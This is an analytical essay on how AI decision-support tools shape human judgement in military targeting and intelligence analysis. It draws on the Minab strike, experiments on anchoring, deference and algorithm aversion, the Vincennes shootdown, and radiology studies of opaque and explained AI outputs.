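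*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but if the person who approved the strike had only the old label to rely on, the label in practice determined the decision.

After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check the users had imagined was feasible, though it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective, since the government was responsible for the data.

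### What an inherited label does

The case would be instructive even if no AI had been involved, because an outdated label can lead to deaths without an algorithm. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

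Even a low rate of change can leave many errors in a long list. Suppose that one site in 500 changes its use each year and that nobody updates the database. After ten years about 2 percent of the labels are wrong, or about 20 in a list of 1,000 sites. Software that ranks the list by military importance will rank those 20 sites by their outdated labels. Testing the software against the database would not reveal these errors, because the database contains the same labels.

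Ranking can also hide a label's age. An officer who reads a DIA entry from 2012 can see that it is old if it is dated, but when the same entry appears as number 40 on this morning's list of recommended targets, it looks like new analysis. Just Security raises this possibility about Minab, writing that AI may have given the old classification a "false aura of analytical confidence".

Later checks give little protection if they all start from the same record. Suppose five people review a target, and each would independently catch half of all mislabelled sites. Only about one error in 32 would get past all five. But if they all consult only the same database entry, every error in it gets through. A military lawyer who relies on stale DIA data will find the target lawful, and an officer who estimates civilian deaths in what is recorded as an empty naval building will arrive at a number near zero.

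A search tool can make this worse. Suppose an officer does look for more information, and searches for the building's name as listed in the database. Reports that call it a naval facility appear first. The school's website, which never uses that name, appears far down the results or not at all. Even though she has checked, as a careful officer should, the evidence she sees depends on the database's label.

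Software could also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. That seems right, and the check seems inexpensive. However, it would not flag a hospital missing from public maps, and an officer used to working from flags might take the lack of one as clearance.

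### A summary without its caveat

Intelligence reports contain many qualifications, which a summary can drop. Suppose a report reads, "A source reports a launcher at the farm. His last two reports from this district were wrong, and he did not see the vehicle himself." A language model shortens it to "Source reporting indicates a launcher at the farm." The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the reasons to doubt that the launcher is there. The reader could open the original, but the summary was meant to save her from doing that, and it gives her no reason to pick this report out of sixty.

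Losses also build up when staff summarise summaries. Suppose a report passes through an analyst's digest, a daily summary and a commander's briefing. If a caveat has a 90 percent chance of being kept at each stage, it reaches the commander about 73 percent of the time.

Language models tend to drop this kind of qualification, at least with scientific texts. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when instructed to be accurate, and three of them did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by people. These rates are of little use now, because newer models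 have replaced all ten and intelligence reports differ from reports of clinical trials. The more informative result is that the summaries tended to state findings with more certainty than the original texts.

Models can also add false claims. Torpey describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. That error could have had worse consequences than most missing caveats. But a reader can ask where a false claim in the text came from, while nothing in the text would prompt her to ask about a missing caveat.

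If twenty analysts read only the same summary, and it omits the warning that a source was unreliable, none of them will see that warning. People drop caveats too, and a tired analyst at the end of a shift may drop more than a model does. But analysts who each read the originals will forget different things, so one of them may still remember the warning in a meeting.

### Choosing the question

A summary affects which facts an analyst has. Debora Pfaff, of the US National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal in 2026 that generative AI also influences, at an earlier stage, how analysts frame a problem and which options they construct. In her account, previous technologies mostly changed the inputs, through better sensors, more data and faster processing, while people still formed the hypotheses and argued over them. A system that drafts hypotheses and explanations takes part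 in the reasoning by shaping what analysts think about before they reach a conclusion. A colleague does this too, but the system can do it at every step and for every analyst at once.

Suppose an analyst asks a model what the lorry under the trees could be, and it lists a launcher, a fuel carrier and a mobile command post. She weighs the three carefully and finds that the evidence best fits a launcher. She never considers that it might be a farmer's lorry parked in the shade, because all three suggestions were military. No evidence is missing from her folder, which includes a photograph of hay bales in the next field. But the photograph would help her decide whether the lorry is military at all, and she isn't asking that.

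Pfaff also expects models to draw analysts towards the most common interpretation, which would work against the intelligence agencies' rules on dissent and alternative analysis. She worries that junior analysts will learn less if a model replaces discussion with a mentor, and that analysts under pressure will judge the machine's reasoning instead of interpreting the evidence themselves.

Her argument is plausible, but it comes in a short research note that reports no experiment. The software could also widen an analyst's view rather than narrow it. An analyst working alone may think of launchers out of habit, because she has spent a year looking for them. If she asks a model for ten explanations, including dull ones, hay may be among them. Whether the software narrows or widens her view probably depends on whether she asks before or after making her own list, and on whether her colleagues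 all use the same model. An agency could vary both and measure the effect.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), an Alan Turing Institute study commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ, puts more weight on what analysts miss without AI. It found that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence assessments, but warned that refusing to use AI could itself breach the standard of comprehensive coverage, because people can't read enough of the material to find the patterns in it. That warning is a fair answer to anyone who would remove the software to end its omissions. Without a ranking, the analyst with 1,000 vehicles would still have time for only 50, and would find two launchers instead of 30.

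Few published experiments seem to test how AI summaries change the judgements of working intelligence analysts. Peters and Chin-Yee measured texts, not readers, and Epstein and Robertson studied voters and the order of web pages. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving one group of analysts a set of original reports, a second group a summary that keeps the caveats, and a third group the same summary without them. Both summary groups could open the originals with one click. The researchers would then compare how likely each group thinks the lorry is to be a launcher, and record how many people in the third group open the report that casts doubt on it.

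## When operators follow recommendations and when they resist

Unlike a summary, a recommendation gives the operator a conclusion, for instance that the lorry is a launcher or that a certain aircraft should strike it. She usually can't tell whether the recommendation changed how much evidence she wanted before agreeing, although it seems easier to resist than an omission because she can see it and knows she may refuse it. Researchers have tested such advice on civilians, chess players, cadets and soldiers, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

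### How a recommendation changes a judgement

A recommendation can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and then asking them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. Suppose software gives a lorry in a photograph an 80 percent chance of being a launcher. The analyst sees no crew or support vehicles, so she lowers the figure to 65. If the software had given 30 percent, she might have looked at the same photograph and raised the figure only to 45.

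A recommendation can also act as a default, the outcome if the operator does nothing more. Suppose she can approve with one click but must write a justification to reject. She has 60 recommendations to review in a shift and doubts 12 of them. If each justification takes five minutes, rejecting all 12 takes an hour, so she will probably save her objections for the worst cases. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the software. If approval required the justification instead, the same effort would push her towards rejection.

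Finally, the operator may treat the recommendation as evidence and require less from other sources, and up to a point she should. Suppose she thinks a launcher is as likely to be present as not, and wants to be 80 percent sure before saying yes, or odds of 4 to 1. If the software is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not a launcher is present, a yes from it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Her own evidence then has to multiply them by only about 1.7. After a no, she needs more evidence of her own to overrule the software. Her mistake would be to lower her standard by more than the software's accuracy justifies, or to lower it after a yes without raising it after a no.

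### The same accuracy with a lower standard

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether the design of an AI aid changes this standard. Their 290 British participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some sets contained words that suggested a theme without forming one. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The researchers prepared the AI's output in advance so that it was right 70 percent of the time.

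One group had no AI. A second saw only a yes-or-no recommendation, a third also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth could explore alternative interpretations as well. The last group used a "hypothesis-driven" design that let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but gave no recommendation.

The groups differed in their decision threshold, c, but not significantly in accuracy or in discrimination, d'. Without AI, c was 1.16, meaning that people were reluctant to say yes. A plain recommendation lowered c by 0.19, a recommendation with alternatives to explore lowered it by 0.21, and an explained recommendation lowered it by 0.34. The hypothesis-driven design had no significant effect on c. People with that design took longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw a plain recommendation.

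The size of the shift is easier to judge in errors. If d' were 1, someone with a threshold of 1.16 would find about 25 of 100 real themes and accept 5 of 100 false ones. With the threshold lowered by 0.34, they would find 37 real themes, about 50% more, but accept 9 false ones, nearly twice as many.

The unaided standard may not have been the right one, though Benk and Miller imply that it was by calling this a hidden bias. People without AI said yes so seldom that a lower threshold moved them closer to neutral, which could be an improvement in a task where a miss is costly. A lower threshold alone also doesn't show that anyone misused the advice, since a yes from a fairly accurate system is a reason to need less evidence. But using such advice well should also have made people better at telling real themes from false ones, and the d' of people with AI was no higher than that of people without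 it. This may be because the same puzzles were hard for both the AI and the participants, in which case its advice would have added little.

The threshold also fell with practice, from the first ten puzzles to the second ten, for people who saw plain or explained recommendations. It did not change significantly for those with the hypothesis-driven design or no AI. Benk and Miller describe the recommendation as a "moving anchor". An operator in this position would not notice a change in any single case, because her idea of how much evidence is enough would have changed.

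They add that experts are as susceptible as novices, but the evidence for this is weak. All the participants were lay people. Some knew more than others about the kind of puzzle used, but this knowledge didn't predict their threshold. An imagery analyst with ten years of training may have a firmer standard than someone who is good at word games.

### "Look here" and "do this"

Software can tell people only that a decision matters, instead of recommending an answer. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, compared the two approaches with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. Each played full games under three conditions. In some games, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it gave an attention signal, which marked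 the moment as critical without suggesting a move. In the rest, the players had no help.

Action signals helped most at the moment they appeared, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted" the signals. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but players who received them slowed down and played better afterwards. Both kinds of signal were better than no help. For expert players, attention signals gave over 70 percent of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players gained less from them.

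The advice in this experiment was extremely accurate, so bad moves did not cause the harm. Poulidis and colleagues attribute it to an "uncharted waters" effect, in which the advice interrupted the players' own thinking and left them unprepared for the position it led to. A commander who adopts a software-generated plan without working out why it is good could be similarly unprepared on the second day of an operation, when the enemy has done something unexpected. An analyst who reviews separate lorries is at less risk, because her next case doesn't depend on her last.

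Military software that only directs an operator's attention can still reveal its recommendation when there are few options. A chess player who learns that a position is critical still has perhaps thirty legal moves to choose from. An analyst deciding whether a lorry is a launcher has only two possible answers, and if the software marks only the lorries it classifies as launchers, a mark practically gives the answer. To avoid this, the software would also have to mark lorries it rates as harmless but hard to classify. The analyst would then know only that a marked lorry deserved a closer look.

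### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct test of deference among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. To match the cadets, they included only civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

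Participants identified each aircraft by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. They gave a first answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. In the first five rounds, the picture always contained enough information to check the advice. In the last five, which were harder, a missing feature could make this impossible, so Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds.

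According to the paper's summary tables, cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time and civilians 23 percent, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. The comparison below uses the figures in the text because Kahn and colleagues break those down by type of adviser.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
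| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians. The adjusted estimate is more informative because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and accounts for differences in practice score, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. The cadets' advantage may be larger than it looks, because only people whose first answer was right can switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Cadets probably gave more right first answers, so they had more chances to make this mistake.

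The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they seem to have included nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of these came with AI advice, which makes about 520 rounds. They report 516. The advice would have been right in about half of these, or 258. Many of the 229 reported rejections of right advice were probably cases in which the cadet had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. Otherwise, cadets would have turned down right advice in almost nine cases out of ten.

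If so, the 44 percent includes agreement with the machine and can't support the paper's conclusion that both groups showed algorithm aversion far more often than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The chess players in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* also ignored too much high-quality advice in favor of their own ideas, which hurt the weaker players more.

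Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, while civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. But knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for it, so something else about the cadets may matter more.

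The cadets may have resisted recommendations more than the civilians because they were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would give, and someone who has just guessed has little reason to defend the guess against an adviser. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part, 2022 or 2025, and chatbots became common between those years. A better comparison would test cadets and other American students in the same month, after training both groups to identify the aircraft equally well.

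Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser (6.5 percent) as for a human one (6.1 percent). They responded more to how the adviser's testing was described, changing 8.5 percent of answers when it had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when testing was supposedly still under way. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Both kinds of adviser were right half the time, so the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was well calibrated, and outside the laboratory it is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested system. But a supplier's exaggerated description could also mislead cadets more than civilians.

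### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Israeli military personnel, by contrast, distinguished between machines and people. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross with 2,015 participants. The researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, and compared decisions based on its output with decisions based on information from human intelligence officers. On their University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they had left open whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective or prefer human assessments because of the AI's limits.

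Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than from a machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this setting. Giving participants more detailed information narrowed the gap. Shereshevsky writes that it disappeared, but the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says only that explanatory features reduce the aversion. Both could be true if the remaining gap was too small to be statistically significant. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, so they don't show how much it matters.

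A commenter on the Schneier on Security post, citing the paper's figures, says the first experiment omitted the extra detail and the second included it, as three pieces of source data. If so, the effect of the detail was measured by comparing two experiments, and differences between their participants could explain some of it.

Perhaps these participants distinguished between human and machine, when the cadets hardly did, because their task was different. The cadets had to identify an aircraft, while the Israelis had to decide whether to approve a strike that might kill bystanders. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) that people object to machines making life-and-death choices, so an officer might accept a machine's identification but not its judgement that a strike is worth the deaths. Blame may also matter, because Kahn and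 colleagues cite research showing that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Refusing a strike is a form of inaction, and an officer who approves one on a machine's advice may have no colleague to share the blame if it goes wrong. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other in a targeting task.

Preferring human information is not necessarily a mistake, because a lower approval rate doesn't show that the rejected advice was good. An intelligence officer's report implies that someone has considered the case, and the reader can call that person. A participant who knew nothing about the software's error rate had reason to be more careful with it.

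The preference for human advice also does not mean that people checked the software's recommendations enough. Suppose officers approve 90 percent of the strikes that colleagues recommend and 80 percent of those that software recommends, but only 60 percent of the software's strikes deserve approval. The officers are averse to the software relative to human advice, but they still approve at least 20 bad strikes for every 100 it recommends. The experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not trust a recommendation more because a machine produced it, but weaker evidence on whether soldiers approve too many recommendations, whatever the source.

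The finding about detail is similarly ambiguous. The Israeli researchers associate detail with more thoughtful evaluation, and participants who can see the underlying data may well judge the recommendation better. But in Benk and Miller's experiment, explained recommendations lowered the decision threshold more than plain ones without improving accuracy. Extra detail could make approvals better match the evidence, or it could just make people more comfortable approving. To find out which, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and see whether the added detail helped people reject them.

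### The airliner shot down in 1988

Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues describe this as harmful rejection because, in their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

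The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, complicates this account. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis had the right data, but that is not quite the same as giving the crew a verdict that they then overruled. The investigators thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. This suggests that crew members misread or misremembered their screens because they expected an attack, and that they may have believed throughout that Aegis's data supported them.

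If so, the Vincennes case is strong evidence that a correct output can fail to influence a decision, but poor evidence that the crew distrusted machines. In 2003, Patriot crews accepted a false classification of a friendly aircraft as a missile, while the Vincennes crew missed accurate signs that an aircraft was harmless. Both crews feared an incoming attack and fired, even though the first case looks like too much trust in the machine and the second like too little. The year before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the frigate Stark, and killed 37 sailors. People who feel that hesitating could kill them probably need much less evidence to believe in a threat than to believe they are safe, so they may accept machine output that confirms their fear and overlook output that doesn't.

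### What the dispute is about

Critics of military AI often assume that operators defer to it. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the separation between decision support and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice", because automation bias leads people to rubber-stamp what the AI proposes. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writers have repeated this assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence from targeting. The Australian cadets who disregarded labels on video clips also give reason to doubt that operators defer automatically.

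The disagreement also exists inside armed forces. An investigation published in the NZ Herald describes a fierce debate at the top of the Israeli military over the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. It reports that the debate began years before the attacks of October 2023.

The two sides are partly addressing different problems. Khlaaf worries that the human check changes nothing, which could be true even if operators have no special faith in machines. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points to AI serving speed more than accuracy in that war. An officer under orders to approve many targets quickly may approve a bad recommendation that he would have questioned in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if the rules require staff to trust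 an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the rules, and testing individual operators for automation bias won't reveal it.

These experiments probably understate how far individuals would follow a good system. The cadets' adviser was right only half the time, which anyone who could recognise the aircraft might soon have noticed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen a system identify hundreds of lorries correctly is likely to trust its next answer more than a cadet on his seventh aircraft would. On the other hand, the cadets could earn only bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course, and people deciding whether to kill someone may take more care.

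Participants also knew when they were receiving a recommendation, and the cadets and the Israeli personnel were told whether it came from a person or a machine. An officer who reads an intelligence report may not know that software chose its contents or drafted its main judgement, in which case aversion to machine advice would not lead him to resist it.

A low rate of changed answers can also hide a change in the standard an analyst uses for her first answers. Suppose that in her first month, software recommends classifying 300 lorries as launchers. Before seeing its advice, she judges 150 of them to be launchers. After seeing it, she changes her mind on 15 of the other 150 (10%), so she approves 165. Six months and thousands of recommendations later, the software recommends the same classification for another 300 similar lorries. She now judges 230 to be launchers before seeing its advice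 and changes her mind on 7 of the other 70 (again 10%), so she approves 237.

In both months she switches to the software's answer in one out of ten disagreements, but the number of answers she changes has fallen by half. An evaluator who counted changed answers would conclude that she had become more independent, although her approvals have risen by more than 40 percent. She may have learned from the software what launchers look like, or she may now accept less evidence, and her switching rate would be the same in either case.

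## Whether opacity pushes the human out of the decision

An analyst who approves more lorries as launchers after six months with the software may have learned from it what launchers look like, or she may have picked up its mistakes. She can't easily tell which, because her screen doesn't show why the software marks one lorry and not another. A system is opaque when its operator can't see why it gave an output or what data the output is based on. A common argument is that opacity can turn her approval into a formality, even if she is careful and the rules put her in charge.

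### Workings, data and secrecy

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model's workings may be opaque. A system is opaque in practice when a person could understand it but lacks the training or the time. For instance, developers may retrain a model so often that nobody can finish reviewing one version before the next arrives. A system is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, could work out how its inputs led to its output. Wood and Rebera think nearly all models that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways. Opacity prevents the analyst from checking whether the model's output depended on something relevant, such as the lorry's chassis, or something irrelevant, such as the gravel under it.

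An operator could understand perfectly how a model works and still not know where its data came from. Without knowing what data it was trained on, she can't judge whether the training covered the terrain or type of vehicle at hand. She also needs to know where its current inputs come from to check whether they are up to date and whether two reports share one source. In Minab, an officer needed to see the age of a database label, which even a full explanation of how any model worked would not have shown.

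Secrecy means that somebody has the answer but won't or can't share it. A supplier may treat its test results as a trade secret, and an agency may classify the source of a report. This stops the operator from checking the system's record. The radiologist Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a doctor who oversees an algorithm must understand its provenance, its calibration (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right) and how it fails in the local population. A supplier could provide much of this information without explaining individual outputs. A contract or an order can end secrecy, and better records can show how old a label is, but neither makes a large neural network interpretable.

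### The argument, and a man without a weapon

The argument that opacity removes the human from the decision has five steps:

1. The operator cannot see the reasons for an output.
2. Without reasons, she cannot weigh the output against her own evidence.
3. She can therefore only accept it or ignore it.
4. A good track record and pressure from the institution make ignoring it costly.
5. So she accepts it, and her approval stops making a difference.

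The operator usually can't see the reasons behind the model's output, but she may have reasons of her own. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque system flags an unarmed man as a threat. Someone reviews the video, sees that he has no weapon, and takes no action, without learning or needing to know why the system flagged him. The example assumes that the video exists and that somebody has time to watch it.

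Operators cannot check some outputs by eye. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for France's data-protection authority, points out that to propose an alternative to a numerical score, a person would usually have to repeat the inference that produced it. An analyst can check the label "launcher" against a photograph, but if software uses two years of phone records to give a man a 0.82 likelihood of belonging to an armed group, she has no comparable image to check. The argument that opacity pushes the human out of the decision is therefore much stronger for systems that nominate people by their patterns of behaviour than for systems that recognise objects.

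The claim that weighing an output requires reasons also has support in *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophy paper on medical AI. It argues that to engage critically with a model's recommendation, clinicians need to understand how the model reached it. An analyst can measure a lorry's wheelbase if a colleague cites it as the reason for calling the lorry a launcher, but she has no such feature to check if a model gives only the label. She may, however, know the measured error rate for such labels, which is itself a reason to believe or doubt one.

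### A 95 percent accurate system and a load of hay

Suppose tests show that the software marks 95 percent of launchers and leaves 95 percent of other lorries unmarked. It marks a lorry, and the analyst sees hay on the back. She would expect to see hay on 5 percent of launchers, because a few crews use it as a disguise, and on 40 percent of other lorries. To combine the mark with the hay, she multiplies the odds:

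odds after = odds before × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.05 / 0.40)

The mark multiplies the odds by 19 and the hay divides them by 8. The result depends heavily on how common launchers are in the area.

| Share of lorries that are launchers | Chance after the mark | Chance after the mark and the hay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 70% |

An analyst can correctly read "95 percent accurate" as a 95 percent chance that a lorry the software marks is a launcher only if half of all lorries are launchers. She also needs to know what the 95 percent measures, because where one lorry in 20 is a launcher, software that never marked anything would classify 95 percent of lorries correctly.

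So, contrary to the claim, she can weigh an opaque output against her own evidence. But the multiplication assumes that the mark and the hay are independent evidence. If the model based its mark on the chassis and ignored the load, the hay is new information. If it had learned how crews hide launchers and took the hay into account, dividing by eight could count the hay twice, and the true chance could be well above 11 percent. The mark alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the model's opacity does real harm here.

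Testers could check how reliable the model is without understanding how it works, by running it on many lorries carrying hay and counting how often its marks were right. Barot recommends using information of this kind, such as error margins, known limitations and the tasks a system does badly, as a guide when nobody can see how the system works. But testers can only prepare figures for observations they have thought of, and the analyst may see something nobody anticipated. If the supplier keeps the results secret, she can't find out how the model reached its marks or how often they were right in testing.

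### Opaque instruments and opaque people

Opacity alone doesn't remove a person from a decision. People have always relied on things they couldn't explain, and a commander who acts on a trusted scout's report is still making a decision. Few navigators could say how a satellite receiver calculates their position, and no intelligence officer can inspect an informant's mind. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) acknowledge in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* that experts often can't fully explain their own reasoning either.

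I think this objection defeats the argument in its general form, though some differences remain.

A satellite receiver fails in a few ways that its users learn to recognise, and a commander can question a scout. A yellow box offers neither safeguard, though users can still learn how a system tends to behave. Some of that knowledge stops applying when the system changes, as it did for Maven's users when other models replaced Claude.

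### What radiologists did with unexplained marks

Lebovitz and colleagues also provide evidence on whether people can only accept or ignore an opaque output. They observed radiologists at a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often conflicted with the doctors' judgments and came without explanations.

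The lung radiologists formed their own view first, then investigated each marked area by zooming in, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. One was puzzled by three marks on areas he had passed over. He rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The breast radiologists, who spent less than three minutes on an average case, glanced at most conflicting marks and dismissed them. One said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." In the breast and bone-age departments, doctors either regularly ignored the output or accepted it without much reflection.

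Opacity can't explain the difference, since the tools were opaque in every department. The lung radiologists could check a mark against older scans and a size standard, and they valued a tool that sometimes found things they had missed. The breast radiologists complained that theirs marked too many harmless spots. The departments differed in too many ways for the fieldwork to isolate a cause or establish whether ignoring the breast tool helped or harmed patients.

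Other evidence also shows opacity leading people to resist. Barot describes a 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes in which people given reliable marketing forecasts mostly ignored them, or made them worse by adjusting them. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) cite a Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed down to question the system's logic. The Israeli personnel in "Black Box Warfare" became less averse to machine information when it came with more detail. People who ignore an opaque system still make the decision themselves, but they don't benefit from what the system got right.

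### What it costs to refuse

The risk an operator takes by ignoring the output depends on which mistakes the organisation punishes. Barot notes that if an organisation attributes a decision to the algorithm, a person who departs from it takes on a responsibility she could have avoided. At the American hospital, by contrast, the doctor was still responsible, and one lung radiologist asked how anyone could trust the machine that much. A breast radiologist explained that if an area worried her, she couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the tool had marked nothing.

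A headquarters that demanded justifications only for refusals would create the opposite incentive, even if the software listed all its reasons. Opacity makes an officer's position there worse by leaving her less to say in her defence. She can answer a superior with "There is hay on the back", but "I don't trust the score" is hardly an answer when the system has been right for months.

The argument therefore applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. An officer's approval is unlikely to change the outcome if she has nothing to check a score against, has no error rates for similar cases, and must justify every refusal to a superior. But if she has a clear photograph and the authority to act on it, she can overrule a system even if she doesn't understand it at all.

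### Explanations as a remedy

If missing reasons cause part of the problem, software that gives reasons might solve it. Experiments outside the armed forces, most of them with doctors, have had mixed results.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's output, reduced the bias from misleading AI advice in a 2026 experiment that Pesapane led. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, then with advice and heatmaps. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one category. When the altered advice appeared before the readers' own decision, it biased them in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. For the two junior readers, the count fell from 25 of 60 cases to 12. Even with heatmaps, the altered advice biased the most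 experienced pair in about one case in six.

The heatmaps may have helped less than these figures suggest. They always came in the last round, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers also altered the model's recommendations, but the heatmaps may still have matched its original reading and so helped to expose the change. When a model makes a mistake of its own, its heatmap would come from the same mistake and might not reveal it.

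Written reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 paper by Song and colleagues, in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from language models. In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Across the cases, higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but raised the odds that they would accept wrong ones by 71 percent. Expertise lowered those odds. Some of the effect may come from the cases, because a model can produce a more persuasive rationale for a wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one.

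Explanations can also make people trust an AI more quickly without making that trust more accurate. A 2024 study by Yi, Huang and colleagues, described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, compared local explanations, which highlight part of an image, with global ones, which show similar past cases. Doctors tended to trust the AI more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right. When the AI's advice was correct, their accuracy was 92.8 percent with local explanations and 85.3 percent with global ones, but when it was wrong, accuracy was only 23.6 percent with local explanations and 26.1 percent with global ones.

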